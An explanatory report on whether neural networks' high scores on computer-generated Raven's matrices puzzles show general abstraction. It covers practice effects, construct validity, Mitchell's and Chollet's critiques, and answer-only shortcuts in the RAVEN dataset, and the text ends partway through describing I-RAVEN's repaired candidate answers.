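# What High Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices Show About Abstraction in Neural Networks

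## Raven's matrices and the networks trained to solve them

Raven's Progressive Matrices are visual puzzles that psychologists have used since the 1930s to estimate people's general reasoning ability. Each puzzle shows an arrangement of figures with a piece missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing piece from several options. In the late 2010s, AI researchers began training neural networks on computer-generated puzzles in the same format. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. By 2022, some of these networks had scored above the average human test-taker. Psychologists take a person's high score as a sign of a general ability to reason about unfamiliar material. This report evaluates the claim that a network's high score likewise shows some general ability to form abstractions and make analogies.

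### The human test

John C. Raven devised the first version of the matrices while studying with Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, trace the format to the needs of a study of how heredity and environment contribute to intellectual disability. The study involved testing parents and children of all ages in homes, schools and workplaces. Some of these people could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions. The study therefore could not use the existing intelligence tests, which took hours, or any test that relied on words.

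Raven published the standard form in 1938. It has 60 puzzles in five sets, and the difficulty rises within each set and from one set to the next. The earliest puzzles show a single patterned image with a hole in it. The later ones show a 3×3 grid with eight figures (the context panels) and an empty bottom-right cell. Below the grid are eight candidate answers, so a random guess is right 12.5% of the time. On the practice item, the examiner may point out the correct answer but never explains why it is correct, because the test partly measures the ability to work out what sort of pattern is present.

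Raven had also studied with the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a common factor, general intelligence or *g*, explains this. Raven designed his test to measure one component of *g*, eductive ability, which *Error patterns on the Ravens Standard Progressive Matrices test* (Kunda, 2016) describes as the ability to extract and understand information from a complex situation. Many psychologists now speak instead of fluid intelligence, Raymond Cattell's term for reasoning about new problems without relying on stored knowledge.

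The case for reading the score this way rests on correlations among people's test scores. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) reproduces a map of mental tests, based on the results of 241 high-school students, in which tests with strongly correlated scores are close together. Raven's test is near the centre with other complex reasoning tests, while simpler tests are towards the edge, grouped by subject matter. Carpenter and her co-authors take this as a sign that the underlying mental processes are general, though they add that such correlations need cautious interpretation.

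### Five kinds of rule

The same three psychologists studied how people solve the puzzles. They worked mainly with the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a harder version for more able adults, and found that five types of rule account for almost all of its puzzles. Each rule governs an attribute of the figures, such as size, shade, shape or number.

- Constant in a row: the attribute keeps one value across a row and changes from row to row.
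- Quantitative pairwise progression: the attribute rises or falls by a step from each panel to the next, as when a row holds one, two and then three black squares.
- Figure addition or subtraction: combining the figures in two panels, or taking one away from the other, gives the third.
- Distribution of three values: three values, say a diamond, a triangle and a square, each appear once in every row, in any order.
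- Distribution of two values: a figure appears in two of a row's panels and is absent from the remaining one.

A small puzzle with two rules shows how these combine.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | one circle | two squares | three triangles |
| Middle row | one square | two triangles | three circles |
| Bottom row | one triangle | two circles | ? |

In the top row, both the number of figures and their shape change from panel to panel, so it helps to take the two attributes separately. The number goes one, two, three. The middle row does the same, which supports a progression that adds one figure at each step. The shapes in the top row are a circle, a square and a triangle, in no obvious order. The middle row has the same three shapes in a different order, so the likely rule for shape is a distribution of three values. In the bottom row, the progression requires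 three figures in the empty cell. The row already has a triangle and a circle, so the missing shape is a square and the answer is three squares.

Suppose the candidate answers are one square, two squares, three squares, three circles, three triangles, two triangles, one circle and two circles. A solver who found only the number rule or only the shape rule would still have three candidates left. Raven designed some of his wrong answers this way. Harder puzzles have more rules, or figures whose shade or size varies for no reason, or figures that do not pair up in the obvious way. In one puzzle that Carpenter and colleagues analyse, most people first try to match curves with curves and rectangles with rectangles. This fails because the rules apply to all the horizontal elements together and all the vertical ones together, whatever their shape.

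When the psychologists tested 12 university students on 32 classified puzzles, the number of rules in a puzzle accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between puzzles. Eye movements and spoken comments showed that the students found one rule at a time, through many small comparisons between pairs of panels. In a separate experiment with 45 students, errors on Raven's test correlated at 0.77 with errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle. The experimenters had taught everyone the Tower of Hanoi strategy beforehand, so much of the shared difficulty probably lies in keeping track of goals and partial results. People's scores therefore differ partly because of working memory and not only because of skill at finding abstract relations. A network that receives every panel at once may not have the same memory limit, so it could reach the same score as a person for different reasons.

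### What abstraction and analogy mean here

In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) defines abstraction as extending a concept to new situations, including ones far removed from anything a person can see. She defines analogy-making as mapping the essence of one situation onto a different one, and regards it as the process that drives abstraction. Her running example is the word "bridge", which people easily extend from a structure over a river to the bridge of a song, a bridge loan and bridging the gender gap.

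The puzzle above takes a modest amount of both abstraction and analogy. The solver has to see "one more at each step" as the same pattern whether the figures are circles or triangles, then treat the bottom row as another case of that pattern and fill the gap accordingly. But the rows look much alike and use the same few shapes. Yang and Kunda point out that an interesting analogy joins situations that look quite different, and that rows of a matrix often don't. The solver also doesn't have to search memory for a situation worth comparing, since the comparison is already laid out on the page. The puzzles therefore draw directly on only a narrow part of what Mitchell describes. For people, the evidence that they measure abstraction more generally comes from their correlations with other tests.

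### Generating puzzles by the million

Sixty puzzles are enough to test a person, but Mitchell notes that they are orders of magnitude too few to train and test a deep neural network, which needs at least thousands of examples. Researchers therefore write programs that generate new ones. In 1986, the psychologists Hornke and Habon had already produced 648 puzzles by giving university students a step-by-step procedure to follow by hand. The two collections that most later work relies on are far larger, and both take their rules largely from the 1990 catalogue.

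A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released the first of them, Procedurally Generated Matrices or PGM. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, describe each puzzle as a set of one to four triples. A triple names a relation, a kind of object and an attribute, as in "progression, shape, colour", which means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along the rows or columns. There are five relations:

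- progression;
- consistent union, which is the distribution of three values under another name;
- the logical relations AND, OR and XOR.

The objects are either shapes or background lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour (in practice a shade of grey), position and number. Many combinations, such as a progression on line type, make no sense, which leaves 29 usable triples.

To make a puzzle, the program picks triples at random, then chooses values for their attributes that satisfy the relations. It holds every other attribute fixed or varies it at random as a distraction, provided that no extra rule arises by accident, and then draws the picture. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, show an example with the single triple "AND, shape, position". In every row, the third panel has a shape only where both earlier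 panels have one. The kinds of shape, their shades and the lines behind them are noise. The dataset has 1.2 million puzzles for training, 20,000 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 200,000 for the final test.

Zhang and colleagues, who released the RAVEN dataset in 2019, thought PGM too uniform for its size. Their generator uses an image grammar, a set of instructions that builds a picture as a branching tree. Each scene has either one component or two, such as a left half and a right half or an outer figure and an inner one. Each component has a layout, which fixes the number and positions of its shapes, and the shapes have a type, a size and a shade. Within each component, separate rules govern the layout, type, size and shade. Three of RAVEN's seven spatial arrangements have one component and four rules, and the other four have two components and eight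 rules, for an average of 6.29 rules per puzzle, against 1.37 in PGM. Yang and Kunda, who read the program's source code, found that its designers had written in the seven arrangements by hand, although the grammar could have generated many more.

RAVEN has 70,000 puzzles, with 42,000 for training and 14,000 each for validation and testing. Its candidate answers revealed which one was correct, so other researchers released a corrected version, I-RAVEN, with the same grids and new candidates.

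Generating puzzles by program also changes what makes an answer correct. People taking Raven's test are not told what counts as a fitting completion, and an ingenious person could defend almost any candidate. Barrett and colleagues observe that the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. In a generated puzzle, the right answer is the candidate that fits the rules the program used to create it.

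### How a network learns the task

Most of these networks score each of the eight candidate answers separately, computing a single number from that candidate and the eight context panels. In the DeepMind team's design, one part of the network turns each panel into a list of numbers, a second part compares the panels two at a time, and a third adds up the comparisons and converts the total into the score.

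A standard function, the softmax, turns the eight scores *s*₁ to *s*₈ into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*₈)]

The candidate with the highest probability is the network's answer. During training, the program also computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct candidate. An untrained network that gives every candidate the same score assigns the correct one a probability of 0.125, for a loss of about 2.08. If the correct candidate's score then rises two points above all the others, its probability becomes about 0.51 and the loss falls to about 0.67. After each batch of puzzles, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, which raises the correct candidate's score and lowers the others.

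The loss contains no term for the rule, so any regularity that separates right candidates from wrong ones will reduce it, whether or not the generator used that regularity. Some researchers also train the network to name the rules. Jahrens and Martinetz did not, and their network has the highest PGM score reported below. It went through the training set about 240 times, or some 288 million puzzle presentations, in 27 hours on four graphics cards.

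### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

Researchers measure a trained network's accuracy on puzzles it has not seen before. How much this accuracy shows depends on how new the puzzles are. In an in-distribution test, the puzzles come from the same generator with the same settings as the training puzzles. Each picture is new, but the network may have trained on the same combination of rules and attributes many times. In an out-of-distribution test, the puzzles differ from the training set in a known way. Barrett and colleagues describe training a network on rows in which the number or size of the figures increases, then testing it on rows in which only the shade gets darker. Success would be evidence that the network had learned "increasing" as a concept that does not depend on any one attribute. PGM's designers knew how every puzzle was constructed, so they could control precisely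 how the test puzzles differed from the training puzzles. They divided training from test puzzles in eight ways, and only the "neutral" split is in-distribution.

The best-known scores come from in-distribution tests. In *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) collected the results reported up to then. The highest score on PGM's ordinary split was 98.0%, from Jahrens and Martinetz. On I-RAVEN, a network that Wu, Dong and colleagues (2020) designed for such puzzles in *The Scattering Compositional Learner* reached 95.0%. The college students whom Zhang and colleagues tested on RAVEN averaged 84.4%. Małkiński and Mańdziuk are wary of the PGM score because they think the ordinary split measures whether a network has grasped what a Raven-style puzzle is, and gives little evidence of how it would handle anything new.

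The three percentages allow only a loose comparison between networks and people. Neither network score comes from Raven's own 60 puzzles. The network's score on I-RAVEN is higher than the students' in all seven spatial arrangements, but Wu and colleagues note that the students took the original RAVEN, which has different candidate answers. There is no human average for PGM. Barrett and colleagues thought publishing one would be misleading, because people attempt the puzzles without preparation, while networks have had controlled training on the same kind of material. When the team informally tested people on some PGM puzzles, those with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often got every question wrong.

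## Why practice changes what a Raven's score means

In the DeepMind team's informal trial, people with a lot of experience of matrix tests did better than newcomers, so practice evidently helps, at least on puzzles this hard. Psychologists who give Raven's test to people mostly assume that nobody has practised. Researchers who test neural networks cannot assume this, because networks only become able to solve the puzzles through practice. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a network's score therefore doesn't mean what psychologists take a person's score to mean.

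### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell makes the argument in a few sentences of her 2021 review. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows.

1. People learn to make abstractions and analogies through their experience of the world at large, and Raven's test samples those general skills.
2. Extensive training on the test itself would invalidate it as a measure of those skills.
3. The networks with high scores have trained extensively on puzzles in the test's own format.
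4. The networks' scores therefore lack the interpretation that psychologists give to people's scores.

The same logic applies to a vocabulary test. Someone who knows 45 of 60 words chosen from a dictionary probably knows about three quarters of the dictionary. If that person studied the 60 words beforehand, we can infer very little from the score about how much of the rest of the dictionary they know, even though they do know the words they studied.

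For the same reason, Mitchell's argument would apply even to a network that solved every puzzle by working out the rules. She presents it after setting aside the problem of shortcuts. She also states that the networks cannot transfer their skill to any other task, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Barrett and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, when they released PGM. They warned that people who prepare too much can learn tricks specific to the test that let them avoid the general reasoning it should require. They thought the danger was greater for networks, which can memorise a great deal and exploit superficial statistical patterns. This was the background to their decision not to publish a human average. They also wrote that their networks had solved "a very different problem" from the one people face. The networks were trained on hundreds of thousands of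 examples that applied a small number of relations to a fixed set of attributes, whereas a person has to apply everyday knowledge to an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

Barrett and colleagues were more hopeful than Mitchell. They thought such tests could still reveal something about machine reasoning, provided researchers control how the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles.

### What a score is evidence for

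In psychology, a test's construct is the attribute it is designed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that attribute. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) summarises the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. The same interpretation can therefore be valid for one group of test-takers and invalid for another.

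They also describe the measurement theorist Michael Kane's method of breaking an interpretation into a chain of inferences. For Raven's test, the chain goes from a person's answers to a score, from the score to performance on other puzzles of the same kind, and from there to reasoning about unfamiliar material in general. For a trained network, the first two inferences are usually sound. A network that solves 98% of a large set of generated puzzles will solve about 98% of another set from the same generator.

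The inference to general reasoning is much weaker. Yang and Kunda explain that test developers support this kind of inference by correlating a test's scores with what they should predict, such as later job performance for a recruitment test or scores on other cognitive tests for an intelligence test. Psychologists have collected this evidence for Raven's test from people, but the correlations may not hold among networks. To find out, researchers would have to give many networks many different tasks.

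Peh and colleagues also define the psychologist Samuel Messick's term "construct-irrelevant easiness", which covers anything that makes a test easier for people who lack the skill it tests, such as cheating or a knack for multiple-choice questions. Training on a test's format could have the same effect.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this weakens a score. Suppose that a solver with a general ability to abstract has a 0.9 probability of a high score, and a solver without it has a 0.05 probability. Suppose also that, before the test, the odds that a particular solver has the ability are even. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

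odds after a high score = 1 × (0.9 / 0.05) = 18

Odds of 18 to 1 correspond to a probability of 18/19, or about 95%. If training raises the second figure to 0.9 as well, the ratio becomes 1 and the probability that the solver has the ability stays at 50%, so the score is no evidence either way. If training raises the second figure only to 0.45, the ratio is 2 and the probability is about 67%. The more practice raises the scores of solvers who lack the ability, the weaker the evidence a high score provides.

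### What practice does to people's scores

Psychologists have measured how practice affects people's test scores many times. They usually report the gain as an effect size, *d*, which is the rise in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). One standard deviation on an IQ scale is 15 points, so a *d* of 0.4 is a gain of six points.

Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, bring together meta-analyses of cognitive tests in general, not only matrices.

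| Preparation | Average gain (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Taking the identical test again | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Taking a different version of the test | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| Practising sample items | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Coaching, with instruction and feedback | 0.33 to 0.64 |

Learning how the test works without practising has a negligible effect on scores. Gains from retesting shrink over time but remain noticeable after several years, and people with higher general ability gain more.

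They also found that people often gain almost as much from a new version of a test as from repeating the identical one when the new version changes only surface features, which do not affect an item's difficulty. Test designers distinguish these from the features that make an item hard, such as the number and type of rules. PGM's ordinary split has a similar weakness, because its test puzzles may differ from the training puzzles only on the surface.

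Gains on matrices can be larger than these averages. In *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability*, Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019) gave participants, mostly students, a matrices test seven times, a few days apart. Each session had 13 new puzzles of matched difficulty, and participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. Before the first session, the researchers taught everyone the rules and used exercises to check that they had understood, so nobody could gain by discovering what kinds of rule to look for. Scores still rose by 0.72 between the first and second sessions. Smaller gains followed until the fourth session, when the average reached 9.9 correct answers, up from 7.7 in the first, and then the improvement stopped. These figures come from 225 people. They exclude 51 others who repeatedly got perfect scores and had little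 room to improve, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger.

Practice could raise scores in several ways, which Jendryczko and colleagues say affect validity differently. If practice improves the reasoning ability itself, the score is still a good measure of it. If people learn strategies that work only on this test, such as eliminating wrong answers without solving the puzzle, validity falls. If they become less anxious or come to understand the instructions, validity rises, because their first score was too low. The study found some support for the role of anxiety. Anxiety made six of the 13 puzzles measurably harder in the first session, four in the second and two in the third. But scores kept rising after most of this effect had gone, and the researchers describe the wider evidence on retesting and validity as mixed.

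Researchers have long disputed whether practice can raise general intelligence, *g*. Jan te Nijenhuis and two colleagues addressed the question in 2001 in *Practice and coaching on IQ tests: Quite a lot of g*, which Barrett and colleagues cite when they warn about preparation. In 2007, te Nijenhuis and different co-authors published a meta-analysis with a contrary title, *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g*. They reasoned that if practice raised *g*, people should gain most on the tests that reflect *g* most strongly, but they found that people gained least on those tests.

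Sommer and Arendasy, drawing on a larger body of work, similarly conclude that the gains are limited to the narrow skills people have practised. They favour the explanation that practice helps people match their strategies to the items, and instruction seems to do this too. In one eye-movement experiment they cite, test-takers switched to more efficient strategies after a tutorial on how to solve the items. Even so, coaching adds only a little to what people gain from practice alone.

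Longer and broader training may have a larger effect. Stankov and Lee (2020), in *We Can Boost IQ*, reanalysed an experiment that the Yugoslav psychologist R. Kvashchev carried out in the 1970s. For three years, 149 pupils at one Serbian high school did exercises in creative problem-solving at least once a week, while 147 pupils at another school had ordinary lessons. In one exercise, pupils listed ways for a man tied to a tree to reach a piece of bread hanging five centimetres from his mouth, such as blowing on it so that it swings back to him. A year after the exercises ended, the pupils who had done them had gained about 10 IQ points more than the others across 28 intelligence tests.

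The size of this gain depends on how it is calculated, since an earlier analysis of the same data gave about seven points. Each group also came from only one school, so some of the difference may come from the schools themselves. But the exercises did not resemble the tests, and the first group gained more on 27 of the 28 tests. One would expect gains this broad if general ability had improved. According to Sommer and Arendasy, practicing the kind of item a test uses does not produce such broad gains.

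People may also learn while they are taking a test. Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025), in *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, studied the answers of 765 military recruits to 34 puzzles built from the 1990 catalogue of rules. For a puzzle with a single rule, their model is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = ability − difficulty of the rule + *n* × practice effect

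where *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *n* is the number of times the rule has already appeared in the test. For quantitative pairwise progression, the practice effect was 0.095. A recruit with an even chance of solving the first such puzzle would therefore have a 72% chance after ten earlier appearances of the rule.

Most of the other rules showed no such improvement. Figure addition or subtraction became easier for only 19% of the recruits, and the constant-in-a-row and distribution-of-two-values rules became harder, which the researchers attributed to fatigue or waning interest. None of their models fitted the data well, so the exact figures are uncertain. The recruits who improved most on figure addition or subtraction also tended to do better on a separate set of ability tests (a correlation of 0.25). If that result holds, people's scores on a matrices test partly reflect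 a little learning during the test. The networks discussed here finish training before the test, and their weights stay fixed during it.

### How much validity people lose

Studies of people give only limited support to the idea that training invalidates the test. Sommer and Arendasy report that the items work the same way for people with different amounts of preparation, and that the test keeps its usual relations with other tests. They conclude that ordinary preparation does not harm construct validity, though it can be unfair to people who have no access to it. They make an exception for test-takers who memorise leaked items, because the test then partly measures memory.

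The probability example shows roughly how much practice matters. Suppose that the scores of solvers with and without the ability each follow a bell curve, and that practice moves both curves up by 0.72 standard deviations, the largest gain in the seven-session study. The probability of a high score rises from 0.05 to about 0.18 for solvers without the ability, and from 0.9 to about 0.98 for those with it. A high score then raises a 50% probability that a solver has the ability to about 85%, compared with 95% without practice. An examiner who did not know who had practised would make more mistakes, but would still learn a good deal from the scores.

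People in these studies get far less practice than neural networks do. The participants in the seven sessions saw 91 test puzzles each. PGM has 1.2 million training puzzles, which would take a person about ten years to finish at one a minute, 40 hours a week. I-RAVEN has 42,000, still hundreds of times more than people attempt in these studies. Nobody knows what a person's score would mean after a million puzzles, and because people's gains level off after a few sessions, one cannot simply extrapolate from the human results. Mitchell's second premise therefore rests mainly on the logic of sampling, together with evidence that people's gains from practice stay narrow.

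### Chollet's version: measuring how efficiently a system learns

Two years before Mitchell's review, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a broader argument about any skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People have to learn chess, and someone who can learn to play it well can probably learn many other things. A chess program, however, may play well because its programmers supplied the necessary knowledge, and it may be useless for anything except similar board games. Chollet concluded that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data.

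Chollet gives the extreme case of a program that stores a vast number of situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough stored cases, such a program could master any task for which its developers can generate unlimited data, yet it would have almost no ability to generalise. He therefore advises against using such tasks to measure intelligence. Computer-generated matrix puzzles are a clear example of these tasks, since anyone with the program can produce more.

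His alternative is to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. For a single task, and without some of the details, the measure is

efficiency = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Chollet defines every quantity here except skill by the lengths of computer programs. *S* is the shortest program that reaches the required level of skill, and *H*(*S*) is its length. *H*(*S* | *A*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* given *A*, so it is smaller when *A* contains more information about *S*.

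- Built-in knowledge is [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *I*)] / *H*(*S*), where *I* is the system before training. It is the share of the solution that the designers have in effect supplied.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. At each step, Chollet takes the amount by which the new data shorten the program still needed to produce *S*. He adds these amounts together and divides by *H*(*S*). A slow learner that needs the same lesson many times builds up more experience than a fast one.
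- Generalisation difficulty is *H*(*S* | *T*, *I*) / *H*(*S*), where *T* is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training examples. It is the share of the solution that is still missing from *T* and the untrained system. If *T* already does well enough on the test, the difficulty is zero. (Chollet's prose calls this the share that *T* explains, but his formula gives the share that remains unexplained.)

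The full measure averages over many tasks, gives each task a value, and weights each possible course of training by its probability.

The measure can distinguish between systems with equal test scores, as two invented examples show. Both systems reach the same skill, counted as 1, and both have built-in knowledge of 0.1. The first trains on a few varied puzzles, so its experience is 0.9, and its test has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Its efficiency is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.6. The second trains on so many puzzles that the test contains almost nothing new. Its experience is 1.9 and the generalisation difficulty is only 0.05, so its efficiency is 0.05 / (0.1 + 1.9), or 0.025.

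The ordinary split of PGM resembles the second case. A short program that solved all 1.2 million training puzzles would very probably solve the test puzzles too, so the generalisation difficulty must be close to zero. Even a perfect score would add little to the measure.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no program can work out *H* in every case. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing how much experience systems with similar built-in knowledge need to reach a fixed level of skill. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC on the same principles.

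Chollet's question about efficiency also differs somewhat from Mitchell's. He measures the efficiency of the whole learning system, including the training procedure, and treats the trained network as that system's product. If a system needed a million puzzles to acquire a general ability to abstract, its efficiency would be low, but the trained network would still have the ability. Low efficiency is a good reason not to infer general ability from the score alone, but it does not show whether the network has that ability.

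### Objections to the argument

People also come to Raven's test with training, since they have spent years at school seeing tables, diagrams and number sequences. Stankov and Lee cite a meta-analysis in which each additional year of schooling raised intelligence test scores by one to five IQ points, with an average of 3.4. Barrett and colleagues cite James Flynn's 1987 paper on very large rises in IQ scores in 14 countries, which led Flynn to question what the tests measure. If this experience does not invalidate a person's score, it may seem unfair to discount a network's score because of its training.

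Mitchell accepts that people have had something like training, but she thinks much of it consists of learning basic concepts in early childhood. This makes the difference between people and networks one of degree, and her argument depends on how closely the training resembles the test. Learning to read a table is more like solving a matrix than learning to count is, but the two tasks still differ. A network trained only on puzzles from the test's own generator has had training about as close to the test as possible without including the test puzzles themselves. The objection does show that a human score assumes a certain background, so psychologists need to be careful when they compare people whose backgrounds differ.

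Another reply is that a network's training corresponds to childhood, or even to evolution, rather than to coaching. An untrained network usually starts with random weights and cannot tell a square from a circle. It has to learn to see from the same puzzles that teach it the rules, so counting all of them as practice for the test would be unfair. This seems right about part of the training.

But neither childhood nor evolution consists of matrix puzzles. Chollet points out that evolution can pass on information only about features of the environment that stay stable for a very long time and affect survival. It could not have prepared people for the rules of a particular puzzle generator. Researchers could test the comparison by training a network to see on other material and then giving it only a few matrices. If it did well, the case for treating its earlier training as development would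 be much stronger. General-purpose AI models are closer to this setup, although their training data may also include matrix puzzles.

Even if Mitchell is right, invalid evidence for an ability is not evidence against it. In the invented example, the trained network's score left the probability of general ability at 50%, where it was before the test. Someone with good independent reasons to think a network could form abstractions would have no reason to change their mind on learning that it had practised. Mitchell mostly respects this limit. She writes that it is unclear what the networks have learned, and she bases her flat denial of any general skill on her claim about transfer.

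After heavy training, a failure can be more informative than a success. Suppose that, after training, solvers with the ability have a 99% chance of a high score and solvers without it have a 90% chance. If a solver is initially 50% likely to have the ability, a high score raises that probability only to about 52%, while a low score reduces it to about 9%. This assumes that the low score has no other cause, such as poor eyesight or its equivalent in a network. To learn much from a success, researchers need a test that a solver without the ability would probably fail despite its training.

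### Mitchell's proposals

Mitchell makes seven recommendations for research and testing.

- Use idealised puzzles in place of photographs or ordinary language, so that everyone can see what prior knowledge the task assumes.
- Limit that knowledge to the basic concepts that psychologists think people have from infancy, which concern objects, goals, small numbers and space.
- Test each system on several kinds of puzzle, because researchers who concentrate on one kind may produce methods that work only there.
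- Choose tasks that need little or no training on examples of the same task.
- Include tasks in which the solver has to produce an answer and cannot pick one from a list.
- Have people write and select the test problems, keep them hidden from developers, and replace them regularly.
- Measure how well a system copes with irrelevant detail, with variations on a concept and with more complex examples of it, as well as its overall accuracy.

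The recommendation on training addresses the problem of practice most directly. It would also rule out how researchers have normally used PGM and RAVEN, because a network that starts with random weights cannot learn to solve matrices from only a few examples. Barrett and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests are less demanding, because developers can train the network on as many puzzles as they like.

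## Testing whether the answer can be found without the puzzle

Another reason to doubt a high score is that the options in a multiple-choice test sometimes give the answer away, so a network might get it right without using the puzzle at all. Researchers can check for this by removing the context panels and leaving only the candidate answers. When they did this with RAVEN, one network still chose the right answer 94.2% of the time. The college students, who saw the whole puzzle, averaged 84.4%.

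### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way of getting right answers without the ability a test is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

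Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well, so nothing in those pictures indicated which one the researchers intended: one rule was based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

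Detecting a shortcut like this takes an out-of-distribution test. When part of the input is enough to give the answer, removing the rest is a simpler check.

### How researchers run the check

Barrett and colleagues ran the check on PGM when they released it in 2018. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out the procedure for datasets of any kind. For matrices, it has four steps.

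1. Choose the part of each puzzle to keep, in this case the eight candidate answers.
2. Remove everything else from both the training puzzles and the test puzzles.
3. Train a new network from scratch on what remains. This is the context-blind model.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test puzzles and compare it with 12.5%, the score expected from guessing.

The third step matters because a network trained on whole puzzles might fail on reduced ones simply because it had never received blank panels.

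With RAVEN's 14,000 test puzzles, luck has little effect on the result. A network that guessed every time would nearly always score between 11.9% and 13.1%. To interpret a higher score, suppose that the candidates give the answer away in a share *f* of the puzzles and that the model guesses in the rest:

accuracy = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.125

An accuracy of 94.2% then means that *f* is about 0.93. The formula is only approximate, because a clue may also rule out a few wrong candidates in many puzzles without identifying the right one.

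### The majority vote in RAVEN

RAVEN's program made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. Sheng Hu and colleagues showed, in a paper circulated in 2020 and published in 2021, that this makes it possible to find the right answer from the choices alone. Suppose the right answer is a large black square, and three of the wrong answers change its shape, two change its shade and two change its size. Most of the eight choices are then square, most are black and most are large, so combining the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer.

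| Candidates | Shape | Shade | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | square | black | large |
| Three wrong answers | circle, triangle, hexagon | black | large |
| Two wrong answers | square | grey, white | large |
| Two wrong answers | square | black | medium, small |

Five of the eight candidate answers are squares, six are black and six are large. A solver who takes the most common value of each attribute picks the large black square without knowing any of the puzzle's rules.

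This majority vote almost never fails. If two wrong answers change the same attribute, they must give it different values, or they would be identical. Each wrong value appears only once, so the right value is the most common unless all seven wrong answers change the same attribute.

Hu and colleagues trained two context-blind models on RAVEN: a ResNet, which is a standard type of image-recognition network, and CoPINet, a network designed for matrix puzzles by much the same team that created RAVEN. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, the ResNet reached 71.9% and CoPINet 94.2%. Mitchell puts the ResNet at about 90%, but she may have meant CoPINet's result, since their survey credits both figures to Hu and colleagues. Odouard and Mitchell later wrote in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) that networks trained only on the candidates could exceed 90%, but they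 did not name the networks. Even the lower figure for the ResNet, 71.9%, is more than five times the score expected from guessing.

The flaw undermined a prominent result. *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoPINet and reported that it reached human-level performance on RAVEN. In the layout with one figure above another, CoPINet scored 99.7%, against 81.8% for the students. Its overall accuracy was 91.4% with the whole puzzle available, but rose to 95.0% when Wu and colleagues blanked out the context panels. They concluded that CoPINet had exploited the flaw.

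### Why some networks cannot take the vote

To take the vote, a network has to compare the candidates with one another. Many networks for these puzzles cannot, because they score each candidate separately. Two examples are WReN, the network that Barrett and colleagues designed for PGM, and the Scattering Compositional Learner, or SCL, from Wu and colleagues. The softmax does compare the eight scores, but only after the network has finished computing them. In a given puzzle, a large black square gets the same score whether the other candidates are mostly black or mostly white, so the network cannot favour the most common shade. If the context panels are blank, the score depends only on the candidate's own picture. The network could then beat guessing only if some pictures were right answers more often than others. With blank context panels, SCL scored 12.2% on RAVEN. (The survey lists 94.2%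 for this test, which appears to be an error, since it cites Wu and colleagues' paper.)

CoPINet includes a step that makes the vote possible. It represents each candidate, placed in the grid, as a list of numbers called features, and then adjusts them:

adjusted featuresₖ = featuresₖ − *h*(features₁ + features₂ + … + features₈)

The network learns the function *h*, which summarises what the candidates have in common. If the features recorded each candidate's shape, shade and size, the sum for the example above would include five squares, six black shapes and six large ones, which are the totals for the vote. The real features are less tidy, but this step can still pass on the same information. Zhang and colleagues added the step because psychologists had found that people learn new concepts better when they compare contrasting cases.

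### Repairing the candidate answers

Hu and colleagues created the corrected version, I-RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe its method of generating candidates as iterative and tree-based. A small tree shows how such a method can make the vote tie.

1. Start with the right answer, a large black square.
2. Choose an attribute and a new value for it, such as circle for shape. Keep the original and add a copy with the new value. There are now two candidates, a large black square and a large black circle.
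3. Choose a second attribute and a new value, such as grey for shade. Keep both candidates and add a grey copy of each, which makes four.
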